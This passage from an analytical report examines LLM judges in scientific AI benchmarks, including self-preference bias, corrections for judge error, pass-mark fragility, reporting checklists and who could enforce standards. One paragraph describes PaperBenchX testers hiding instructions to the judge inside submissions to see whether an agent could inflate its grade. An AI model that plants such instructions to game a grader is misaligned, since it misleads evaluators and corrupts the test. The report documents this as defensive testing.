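Liu and colleagues describe an automated grader that considers each criterion separately, but they do not name the model, give its version or print its prompt. They had independent specialists regrade a subset of the answers with the same rubrics. The preprint lists the measures used to compare the two sets of grades, including the average error and the agreement on passes and fails, but it gives no results, so readers cannot tell how closely the grader agrees with experts. It also does not report how many answers the specialists graded.

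OpenAI recruited 453 outside reviewers for LifeSciBench, and more than 96% of them agreed that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. These ratings concern the tasks, not the grades, though readers could easily mistake them for evidence about the grading. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* calls LifeSciBench "externally expert-judged", which could suggest that experts marked the answers.

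OpenAI says it designed LifeSciBench to measure and improve GPT-Rosalind, its own life-science model. GPT-Rosalind came first with an average score of 57.6%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 51.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 51.5%. Liu and colleagues ask readers to bear OpenAI's role in mind. The choice of judge matters most for second and third place, because a slight bias toward OpenAI's writing style would be enough to put GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

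The type of answer may also affect the grades. GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of the time on tasks about moving findings from the laboratory to patients, but only 14.8% on tasks with numerical answers. OpenAI suggests that stricter grading of exact answers may explain part of the gap. A judge can easily reject a wrong number, but it may accept a vague sentence as meeting a criterion about reasoning. Expert grades for each type of task would show how much of the gap comes from the grading.

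Outsiders cannot make this comparison with what OpenAI has published. The preprint contains six example tasks, some with shortened rubrics, and says that licensing, privacy, proprietary information and biological safety may limit further release. Safety is a good reason to withhold some tasks, but it does not explain why OpenAI has not published the judge's name or the agreement figures.

### Testing the judge

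*PaperBench*, an earlier OpenAI benchmark published in 2025, was more open about its judge. It asked agents to reproduce machine-learning papers and graded the results against detailed rubrics. A separate test, JudgeEval, compared the verdicts of several judge models with those of human experts. The best judge used OpenAI's o3-mini model and had an F1 score of 0.83, which the developers considered good enough for it to stand in for a human. This result applies to that judge and to machine-learning papers, so it is not evidence about a newer model that grades biology.

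*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The benchmark comes from the company UniPat AI, not OpenAI. An agent has to submit a program that reproduces a paper's key result. The testers delete any results the agent saved, rerun its program without internet access, and grade only the files that this rerun produces. There are 3,168 grading criteria in all. Ordinary software checks properties such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the criteria that need scientific interpretation.

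Wu and colleagues tested their grading on submissions they already knew to be successful, partly successful, or deliberately faulty. If they corrupted one input, for instance, only the criteria that depended on it should have lost credit. They also hid instructions to the judge inside reports and results, to see whether an agent could raise its grade that way. Such tests are good at finding gross failures but reveal less about borderline cases, where specialists themselves might hesitate. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the judge and human experts.

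A judge is even harder to validate when a task has no reference answer. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives agents scientific data and a neutral goal, and lets them decide what to claim. A judge model, GLM-5.1, applied the same 29 criteria to each of 724 claimed discoveries. The agents earned 83% to 87% of the points for novelty, but only 11% to 16% of those for testing their claims against controls. The scores for controls are easier to believe, because the judge had to find a completed control test in the agent's files. Novelty is hard even for specialists to establish, as the dispute over Anthropic's DNA pattern showed. The judge had not been compared with human experts when the paper was published, though a comparison was planned.

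### Judges that favour their own family

In PaperBenchX, GPT-5.6 Sol graded submissions from itself, a newer OpenAI model called GPT-6 Astra, and eight competitors. This is a problem if judges favour models from their own developer or product line.

The best evidence comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 models answer the same tasks and then grade all the answers. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test, so that they could determine the correct grades without relying on another judge. For the criteria that an answer had failed, they counted how often each judge marked them as met.

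On a set of programming problems, most of the judges made this mistake significantly more often with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. GPT-5 made it about 20 times as often, but 97% of its verdicts were right overall, and the ratio may be large mainly because it made so few such errors on other models' code. One plausible cause is that a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code misunderstands it again when grading. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

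Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that cover matters of judgement such as tone, and found that self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of five judge models did. Because no program can check such criteria, the panel was the standard of comparison, so these figures show how far judge models differ from one another rather than from doctors. Llama 4 Maverick, however, graded its own medical answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

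*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern when eight models ranked medical answers. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Both groups ranked the same answers, so a difference in quality cannot explain the gap, but the result does not show which group was right. Removing the judges' rubric of five general criteria left their choice of best answer unchanged 87.1% of the time. A rubric with 25 specific scientific criteria might constrain a judge more.

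Other biases depend on how an answer is presented. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that early research found judge models favoured long answers, and that changing the order of two answers could change which one they preferred. Grading one answer at a time against a rubric removes the effect of order but not necessarily that of length. A judge may also give credit for a confident tone, which would be especially harmful in science, where a good answer often includes doubts. Testers can check for both problems by padding some answers, or removing their cautious wording, without changing the scientific content. If the new version meets more of the criteria about facts, the judge is responding to style.

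The size of these biases matters for close results. In PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra came first with 59.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 58.2%. A small preference for OpenAI models could account for that lead. So could the 11 tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 refused, for which the testers used a submission from the lower-scoring Claude Opus 5. But the judge placed its own submissions fourth, behind two Anthropic models, and ordinary software did part of the grading. Family preference is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole ranking, but first place is uncertain until a judge from another developer grades the same files.

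### Correcting for a judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the average score. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks as met, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

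Suppose a judge marks 40% of a model's criteria as met, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The true rate is then

(0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 = 28.6%

Out of 1,000 criteria, the model actually meets 286. The judge correctly marks 90% of these (257) as met, but it also wrongly marks 20% of the other 714 (143) as met, for a total of 400. Most of the error comes from false acceptances because there are more unmet criteria than met ones.

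With a stricter judge that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the same answers would score 26.4%. Switching from the lenient judge to the strict one would therefore lower the benchmark's scores by almost 14 points. Two published scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge or if the testers have corrected both for judge error.

A single measure of agreement is not enough to correct for a judge's errors. PaperBench's judge, for instance, had an F1 score of 0.83. If half of the criteria in the test were truly met, that score could come from a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 each, or from a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of only 0.66. If the judge then marked 40% of criteria as met in another evaluation, the true rate would be about 35% in the first case and about 10% in the second.

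The correction also magnifies other errors, because it divides by a number smaller than one. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) cites an AI reviewer of conference papers with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the divisor is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes more than three points in the corrected rate. If a judge guesses at random, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

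### How many answers experts need to grade

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that experts have graded, which adds uncertainty:

variance of the true rate ≈ [variance of the observed rate + (true rate)² × variance of sensitivity + (1 − true rate)² × variance of specificity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose experts grade a random sample of 350 criteria and find that the model met 100 of them. The lenient judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100 met criteria and 200 of the 250 unmet ones, so its error rates are 10% and 20%. Even if it has graded all 19,020 criteria in LifeSciBench, the 95% interval for the share the model truly met runs from about 23% to 34%. More verdicts from the judge would barely narrow the interval, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the expert sample.

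The experts' 350 grades alone would give a slightly narrower interval, from about 24% to 33%. For a single model, then, this correction is worse than simply ignoring the judge. Testers can do better by combining the two sources in another way. In the sample, 90 of the 140 criteria that the judge marked as met really were, as were 10 of the 210 that it marked as unmet. Applying these shares to all of the judge's verdicts gives

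0.40 × 90/140 + 0.60 × 10/210 = 28.6%

with an interval from about 25% to 32%. The drawback is that these shares depend on how good the tested model is, so they do not apply to a better or worse one. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to carry over, which is why the first correction is useful when a benchmark tests many models.

The judge's measured error rates carry over only if it grades all models alike. Suppose two models both actually meet 28.6% of the criteria, and the judge's specificity is 0.80 for the model from its own family but 0.90 for the other. It would report 40% for the first and 32.9% for the second. Correcting both scores with the average specificity of 0.85 would widen the gap from 7.1 to 9.5 points. The expert sample therefore needs enough answers from each family to reveal such differences.

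These intervals assume that the 350 grades are independent. Criteria from the same answer are often related, like BixBench3's files, so the sample should cover many answers.

### What a pass mark does to small errors

A pass mark turns a score into a yes or no, so one wrong verdict can change the result. Suppose a rubric has 25 equal criteria and a pass mark of 70%, which means that an answer needs 18. If the judge errs independently on 5% of the criteria, the chance of a wrong result is:

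| Criteria truly met | Correct result | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Fail | 3% |
| 17 | Fail | 16% |
| 18 | Pass | 48% |
| 19 | Pass | 20% |
| 20 | Pass | 6% |

An answer that meets exactly 18 of the 25 criteria, just enough to pass, is almost as likely to fail as to pass. The judge's errors are more likely to lower its score than raise it, because the judge can wrongly reject any of the 18 criteria the answer meets but can wrongly credit only the 7 it doesn't. The same errors would lower the answer's average score only from 72% to 69.8%.

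Real rubrics can be more fragile, because some criteria carry more weight. In the PILRA task, an answer needs 50.4 of the 72 points to pass. An answer that deserves 54 would get 45 and fail if the judge wrongly rejected one 9-point criterion. Errors may also come in groups, since a judge that misinterprets a method may wrongly grade every criterion about it.

Grading errors can make perfect work miss a very high pass mark. PaperBenchX counts a paper as fully reproduced only if the submission scores above 90%, and its tasks have a median of 38 criteria. With equal weights and the same 5% error rate, a submission that met all 38 criteria would still fail 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, because PaperBenchX uses unequal weights and checks some criteria with a program.

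Pass marks also affect how good the models look. The ten set-ups in PaperBenchX averaged 49.3% when partial work counted, but they fully reproduced only 8.6% of the papers. On 109 LifeSciBench tasks, GPT-Rosalind averaged at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. The pass rate may matter more to a scientist who needs a finished analysis, and the average score to one who plans to correct a draft. Benchmarks should report both, along with how many answers would switch between pass and fail if one or two verdicts changed.

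### Programs, experts and judge models

The correction and the error rates treat experts as always right, but experts sometimes disagree. Testers should have at least two specialists grade the same answers independently. If the specialists agree on 90% of the criteria, a judge that agrees with them on 88% is nearly as good as another specialist. If the specialists agree on only 70%, the criteria they disagree on are probably too vague for anyone to grade reliably, and the designers should rewrite them.

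| Grader | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Numbers, sequences, file formats and working code | It may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form |
| Judge model | Large numbers of written explanations | Its errors may favour certain models or styles |
| Human experts | Disputed cases, and measuring the judge's errors | They are slow, expensive and sometimes disagree |

Many rubrics contain criteria for more than one of these graders. One LifeSciBench task requires a plan to join three pieces of DNA, and its rubric lists the exact short sequences at each join. A program could check these without error if the answer gave them in a fixed format. Another task requires an explanation of whether a set of markers is suitable for studying part of a mouse's brain, and only an expert or a judge model can grade that explanation. Designers should use a program for every criterion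 it can check reliably, so that the judge model gives fewer verdicts for experts to validate.

Human grading is practical on a small scale. Luo cites a review in which experts checked 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, an AI research system, and found 79.4% accurate. The 95% interval is about 72% to 87%, which is narrow enough to support a broad claim about the reports but too wide to rank two close competitors. Luo also warns against treating an AI review and certification by a qualified person as the same kind of evidence, so a benchmark should state who or what graded each part of an answer.

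### Requirements for a judge

A protocol that uses a judge model should have six requirements. None of the three recent benchmarks with a judge meets all of them.

| Requirement | LifeSciBench | PaperBenchX | TruthInsightBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and named judge version | Not named | GPT-5.6 Sol for all systems | GLM-5.1, with its settings |
| Published prompt and rubric | Six example tasks, no judge prompt | Both for 12 of 93 tasks | Rubric and scoring program |
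| Saved answers and verdicts | No release announced | Recorded, no release announced | Agents' files not released |
| Expert-graded sample | Graded, but no results given | None reported | Planned |
| Second judge from another developer | None reported | None reported | Planned |
| Regrading when a judge is retired | No plan given | No plan given | No plan given |

A benchmark should specify the judge model's settings as well as its name. TruthInsightBench, for example, uses GLM-5.1 as its judge, at reduced numerical precision and with reasoning mode turned off. Either setting could change the judge's verdicts, but the developers have not yet tested this.

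Publishing the prompt and rubric creates the same conflict as publishing the tasks. As a compromise, PaperBenchX releases complete grading materials for one task in each of its 12 research areas and keeps the other 81 tasks hidden. Outsiders can then inspect how the judge works without seeing the answers to most of the test. Saved answers and verdicts could reveal the hidden tasks, so organisers may have to share these records with an auditor instead of the public.

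The sample of answers that experts grade should be random, cover every model family and type of task, and include extra answers near the pass mark. The testers should give those extra answers less weight when they calculate the averages. The experts should not know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. At five minutes per criterion, grading 350 criteria would take each expert about 29 hours, a modest amount of work for a benchmark that had 173 scientists writing tasks. The testers should publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model family, with the number of grades used to calculate each figure.

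A second judge from another developer is cheaper than more expert time and can show whether a ranking depends on the first judge's model family. The two judges may agree and still be wrong, because both may have learned the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. They also found that disagreement between judges helps to identify the criteria most prone to bias, which organisers could send to experts. Deleting those criteria would make the grades more consistent but might also remove the hardest scientific questions.

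A closed judge can become unavailable, just like a closed model under test. Organisers should choose its replacement while the old judge is still available, run both on the expert-graded sample, and then have the new judge regrade every saved answer. They do not need to run the tested models again, so even models that no longer exist can stay in the ranking. If they did not save the answers, they have to start a new ranking, because a change in scores could come from either the models or the judge.

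## Reporting standards and who could enforce them

Developers can leave important details out of an announcement, including a judge model's version and error rates. Researchers have written several lists of what authors should report, which anyone can use for free. But each list covers only part of what an outsider needs to know, and few people can make a company follow one.

### What the existing instruments cover

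REFORMS and DOME are for scientists who train a model on their own data. The 32 items in REFORMS range from the study's goals to the limits of its findings, and AI as Normal Technology presents the list as a tool for referees and journals as well as authors. In the three items on leakage, authors explain how they separated training and test data, how they handled duplicates and related records, and why each input is legitimate. Walsh and colleagues published DOME for biologists in 2021 and named it after its four parts: data, optimisation, model and evaluation. Under DOME, authors state whether their training and test sets are independent and how they ensured it, although Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that existing checklists did not address leakage.

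*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers the scores of general models. It combines existing databases into one record per score, because earlier forms that people had to fill in by hand never caught on. Each record shows exactly what the score refers to. In the paper's example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal that sets out a format for short evaluation summaries.

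The MLCommons ontology describes benchmarks rather than results, so a benchmark can get full marks under the ontology's rating scheme even if developers who use it never say which model version they tested. A formal specification by von Laszewski and colleagues, from an MLCommons working group, also covers the computing infrastructure.

NIST's guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, is for the technical staff who run tests. NIST published it as an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have followed, and compliance is voluntary. In their comments, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. Two models can both average 70%, one by solving the same 70 tasks out of 100 on every run and the other by solving each task in seven runs out of ten. A scientist can learn which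 tasks to give the first model, but can't predict whether the second will solve a task on a particular run.

The newest proposal is that researchers keep a decision record, a short account, written as they work, of the choices that AI influenced (Trattner, *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, *PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026).

In the table, "partly" means an author could comply without giving an outsider enough detail to carry out a check, and a dash means the subject is outside the instrument's main purpose.

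| Subject | REFORMS | DOME | Evaluation Cards | MLCommons ontology | NIST draft | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Data release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| Leakage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Repeat runs | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Judge model | – | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Human involvement | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

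REFORMS and DOME get "partly" for repeat runs because they require authors to report uncertainty but let them calculate it by resampling the test data instead of rerunning the model. The six instruments are weakest on judge models and human involvement. None seems to require authors to report a judge's error rates for each model family, or to record how much people helped an agent during a test.

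The reporting checklists also leave a gap for tests of agents. The international guidance that the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published in July excludes these tests and refers readers elsewhere, although many of its practices still apply. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap. It offers a reporting checklist for systems that carry out research themselves, and its audit of such systems recorded where people intervened and whether developers explained how they chose the results they published.

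### Disclosing AI use and documenting it

Many journals already require authors to declare any use of AI. Trattner objects that such a declaration does not show which choices the AI shaped. Suppose an agent proposes five drug targets and a biologist tests one. The biologist can truthfully write that AI helped to generate hypotheses, but readers will not learn what the other four targets were, who rejected them or why. A dated note written when the choice was made would record all three. It would also be more trustworthy than an account written after the experiment had worked, when people may remember their own part as larger than it was. Nobody has yet had time to test whether researchers would keep such notes accurately.

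*Disclosure is not documentation* makes a similar distinction and gives examples of researchers who kept good records. In one study, researchers tested how well language models read emotions from photographs of eyes, and they documented their choice of model, how they accessed it, the dates, the repeated sessions, the prompts and the raw data. Another researcher could try to rerun the study from that record, but not from a one-line declaration.

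People who favour disclosure disagree about its purpose. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a discussion of whether disclosure should mainly serve accountability, reproducibility or ethical transparency. The purpose affects what authors have to report, since naming the person who checked the AI's work may be enough for accountability, but reproducing the work requires the model version and the prompts.

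Supporters of disclosure disagree about enforcement. The International Science Council (2026) backs a global disclosure standard for research articles, which is under consultation. The council wants authors to distinguish minor AI assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's own decisions, but it does not want the standard to become "a policing instrument". The computer scientist Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to make detailed disclosure compulsory. He opens the essay with a two-sentence disclosure of his own, stating that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Its brevity suggests that the effort of writing a disclosure is a poor objection to requiring one, although verifying a disclosure would be much harder.

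### Whether checklists change practice

There is little evidence on reporting standards for AI evaluations. Most of it shows that researchers report too little, which does not prove that a checklist would make them report more.

Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported a score, the tester's records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developer's contained none. Some of the gaps may come from the databases rather than the original reports, and some models do not let users set a temperature. Still, the difference is hard to excuse, because developers had more reason than outside testers to know the settings.

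They also found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't check this when the settings aren't reported.

Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems for automated research. Developers had released code for 20 of them (83%), but only 9 (38%) came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. The sample is small, but reclassifying a few doubtful cases would not close the gap. It suggests that developers have accepted sharing code as a norm, but not making runs checkable.

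Medicine has many reporting checklists, but authors can ignore them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical texts, cites a review of 216 such studies by Vasilev and colleagues. In 211 of them, the authors referred to no reporting standard. The reviewers considered 192 at high risk of bias, mainly because the authors had documented their prompts, model versions and evaluation methods poorly.

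Better evidence on the effect of checklists comes from outside AI. In a randomised trial that Hair and colleagues published in 2019, *PLOS ONE* required some authors of animal studies, but not others, to submit a completed checklist. No paper in either group complied with the whole checklist. A comparison by the NPQIP Collaborative Group, from the same year, was more encouraging. Journals in the Nature group had required authors to complete a checklist that included four precautions against bias. The share of their papers on live animals that reported all four rose from zero to about 16%, while the share in other journals' comparable papers hardly changed. Journals can therefore influence what authors report, but most of the Nature group papers still did not report all four precautions.

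Promises to share materials have also proved unreliable. *Science* began requiring authors to make data and code available in 2011. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) requested the materials for 204 later papers, obtained them for 44% and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

*Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG* describes the checklist that Pineau and colleagues introduced in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By the organisers' count, the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. The organisers introduced a policy encouraging code submission at the same time, so the checklist's contribution to the rise is unknown. Providing code also does not by itself make a result reproducible, since most of the seemingly complete packages in the audit by Angermeir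 and colleagues were unfit for a rerun.

Artifact review, in which volunteers try out the authors' code and data, should catch such packages. But the review is usually optional, and authors with tidy code are more likely to choose it. Comparing papers with and without badges would therefore overstate the benefit of the review.

The largest study of journals' AI policies, by He and Bu, examined writing rather than evaluation. It found that the policies had not curbed the growth of AI-assisted writing, Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. Alex Glynn, a critic of undisclosed AI use, told Bradford that publishers should remove ambiguities, such as exempting "light editing" from disclosure, and retract papers with clear misuse more promptly. The study shows the risk of rules that nobody can check, since editors cannot reliably tell whether an author used AI to polish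 a paragraph. A requirement to submit transcripts would be easier to enforce because editors can easily see whether the file is missing.

### BEACON

Independent examiners are an alternative to checklists. In February 2026, five organisations launched BEACON, the Benchmarking, Evaluation, and Assessment Consortium for Science. Two of them are CASP and DREAM. The other three are OpenADMET, which works on predicting how the body absorbs and processes drugs; Sage Bionetworks, which hosts open biomedical challenges; and CACHE, which tests computer methods for finding molecules that bind a chosen protein. Conscience, the non-profit behind CACHE, coordinates the consortium.

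BEACON plans a think tank to develop test methods and a shared platform for challenges and data. Conscience's *BEACON*, a prospectus for funders, lists six initial areas:

- the structures of the cell's machinery
- the binding of drug-like molecules to proteins
- the assessment of scientific literature
- the mechanisms of disease, starting with Alzheimer's
- computer models of whole cells
- discoveries that concern a single patient.

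The first two areas suit blind tests like CASP's, because laboratories can measure a structure or a binding strength. Literature assessment and single-patient research are much harder to test this way. The prospectus acknowledges that single-patient discoveries have no "ground truth", and BEACON would have to invent a way to assess them without one.

One of its first planned projects has the same difficulty. According to Conscience (2026), BEACON will assess decades of conflicting research on APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, to find out which hypotheses have the best support. It intends to use large language models to help evaluate the studies. These models would in effect be judges without an answer key, so BEACON would have to check their judgments against those of specialists.

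The consortium is a limited partnership that Conscience manages. Its governance committee has eight members, including John Moult of CASP, Gustavo Stolovitzky of DREAM and Saez-Rodriguez. They have more experience of blind assessment than almost anyone, but they would be setting standards for a field whose main competitions they run.

Funding could create a more serious conflict. Conscience is looking for philanthropists and organisations to join as limited partners, each with a seat on the governance committee. The prospectus names no funder and no amount. BEACON wants to be an "unbiased, trusted arbiter", and it has also asked industry to help sustain the work. If a company that develops drug-discovery models became a partner, it would help run the body that tests its products. BEACON could reduce this risk by excluding partners from decisions about any challenge they might enter, and by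 publishing who paid for each one.

BEACON's public descriptions so far contain plans but no completed assessments. The more than 100 challenges in the prospectus are its members' earlier work. In September, BEACON had an hour on the programme of the National Academies' *Science of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2026), a two-day conference in Washington. The consortium cannot make companies take part, so its influence will depend on whether scientists and investors come to distrust systems from companies that don't.

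### Who could require compliance

| Who | Lever | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | Refusing to review or publish a paper until the materials are complete | A company can publish on its own website |
| Conferences | Making artifact review a condition of acceptance | Volunteers have little time and may lack computing power |
| Funders | Withholding money or refusing the next grant | Companies can pay for their own research |
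| Benchmark hosts | Rejecting a score or marking it as unverified | A developer can build its own benchmark |
| Drug regulators | Rejecting evidence in an application | Most AI discoveries come years before an application |
| Governments | Buying only tested systems, running tests, or penalising false claims | Laws are slow to change, and agencies are open to political pressure |

Journals can act fastest. JMIR Publications has adopted *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* for all its journals. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains PLOS's revised rules on AI, though these mainly concern its use and disclosure in manuscripts. But a journal that competes for important papers has a reason to make exceptions, as *Nature* did for AlphaFold 3.

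Funders can act before the research begins. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required applicants whose projects will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing them. It could also require a plan for testing any AI system a project develops, with money in the budget for repeat runs and expert graders so that small groups could afford to comply.

Controlling the name of a benchmark is an underrated way for its host to enforce reporting standards. MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, and owns the trademark. Companies that submit results have to follow common rules, and other participants can inspect the submissions before publication. A company that advertises an MLPerf score without going through this process has to label it as unverified. The organisers of a scientific benchmark could set the same rule, which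 would cover press releases as well as papers. It would have no effect on a company that prefers its own test, such as OpenAI with GeneBench-Pro.

Drug regulators can demand far more evidence than journals can, but they usually need it about the drug rather than the model that suggested it. If an AI system suggests a bad compound, trials should show this regardless of the system's benchmark scores. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed steps for establishing the credibility of AI models that support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but it explicitly excluded drug discovery.

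### What governments ask for now

The United States has a growing number of drafts on AI evaluation. Besides AI 800-2, NIST has proposed NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations designing their own evaluations. The comment period for it ended on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). On 24 November NIST released a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do. NIST announced that draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and comments are open until 22 February. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) NIST is not a regulator, and none of these documents requires companies to do anything.

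NIST has also begun running tests itself, and its first three subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The programme uses test data that developers have not seen, and it is starting with models that process images as well as text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). It is the closest thing in the United States to a government version of CASP for general models.

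The government's work on AI safety shows how fragile such arrangements can be. The centre at NIST that drafted AI 800-2 is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The November draft shows that it still publishes guidance, but guidance cannot replace test results for particular models. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared,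 so outsiders could not judge its test protocol.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing benchmarks into law. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks to assess the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems and to decide which general models pose a "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate models in that category with standardised protocols. However, these requirements are meant to prevent harm, and the act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. A company that used a structure predictor only in its own research would therefore probably not have to prove its claims about the predictor's accuracy under the act.

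Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 110 publications on the faults of benchmarks and warn policymakers against trusting benchmarks too much. A law that relies on a weak benchmark gives it undue authority. They expect benchmarks to matter in audits under the UK's Online Safety Act, which concerns online platforms. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models, but for security risks rather than the accuracy of scientific claims.

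### Voluntary norms, conditions and law

Voluntary norms are easy to set up and revise, and they can influence a company that nobody can compel. OpenAI met some of the mathematicians' requests when it released its 722 manuscripts, although their advisory group had no authority over it. But a company can also choose which parts of a voluntary norm to follow, and OpenAI kept testing its internal models.

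Conditions of publication or funding are stronger because an editor or funder can check that the materials exist before agreeing. Stodden and her colleagues' results suggest that the timing matters, since researchers who promise to share code later often fail to do so. A journal that publishes an uncheckable claim gives it credibility that a company's website does not, which counts against the usual objection that strict journals will drive companies away from peer review. As a compromise, journals could send a confidential system to an independent tester and publish the tester's report with the paper.

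No such condition applies to a company that posts its own report, as Isomorphic Labs did with IsoDDE. Existing law can cover some of these claims. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that an independent test had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and its order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The same principle could apply to a company that uses a benchmark score to sell a scientific model. It would be harder to apply if a company announced a discovery but had nothing for sale, and a regulator would still need experts to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

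A law that prescribed particular benchmarks or metrics would be riskier, because it could lock in a metric that scientists still dispute, as biologists do the metrics for perturbation predictions. A duty to keep records and have evidence for published claims would stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on which test is in favour. Even that duty would cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so there is a case for limiting it to claims that companies use to sell a product or raise money.

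Buyers can enforce standards on their own. Before paying for access to a model, a drugmaker can insist on testing it with unpublished compounds from its own laboratory, and can decline to buy if the developer refuses. It has the money and specialists to run the test, and a strong reason to find out how well the model works. The drawback for science is that the drugmaker will usually keep the result to itself, unless the contract or a later publication makes it public.
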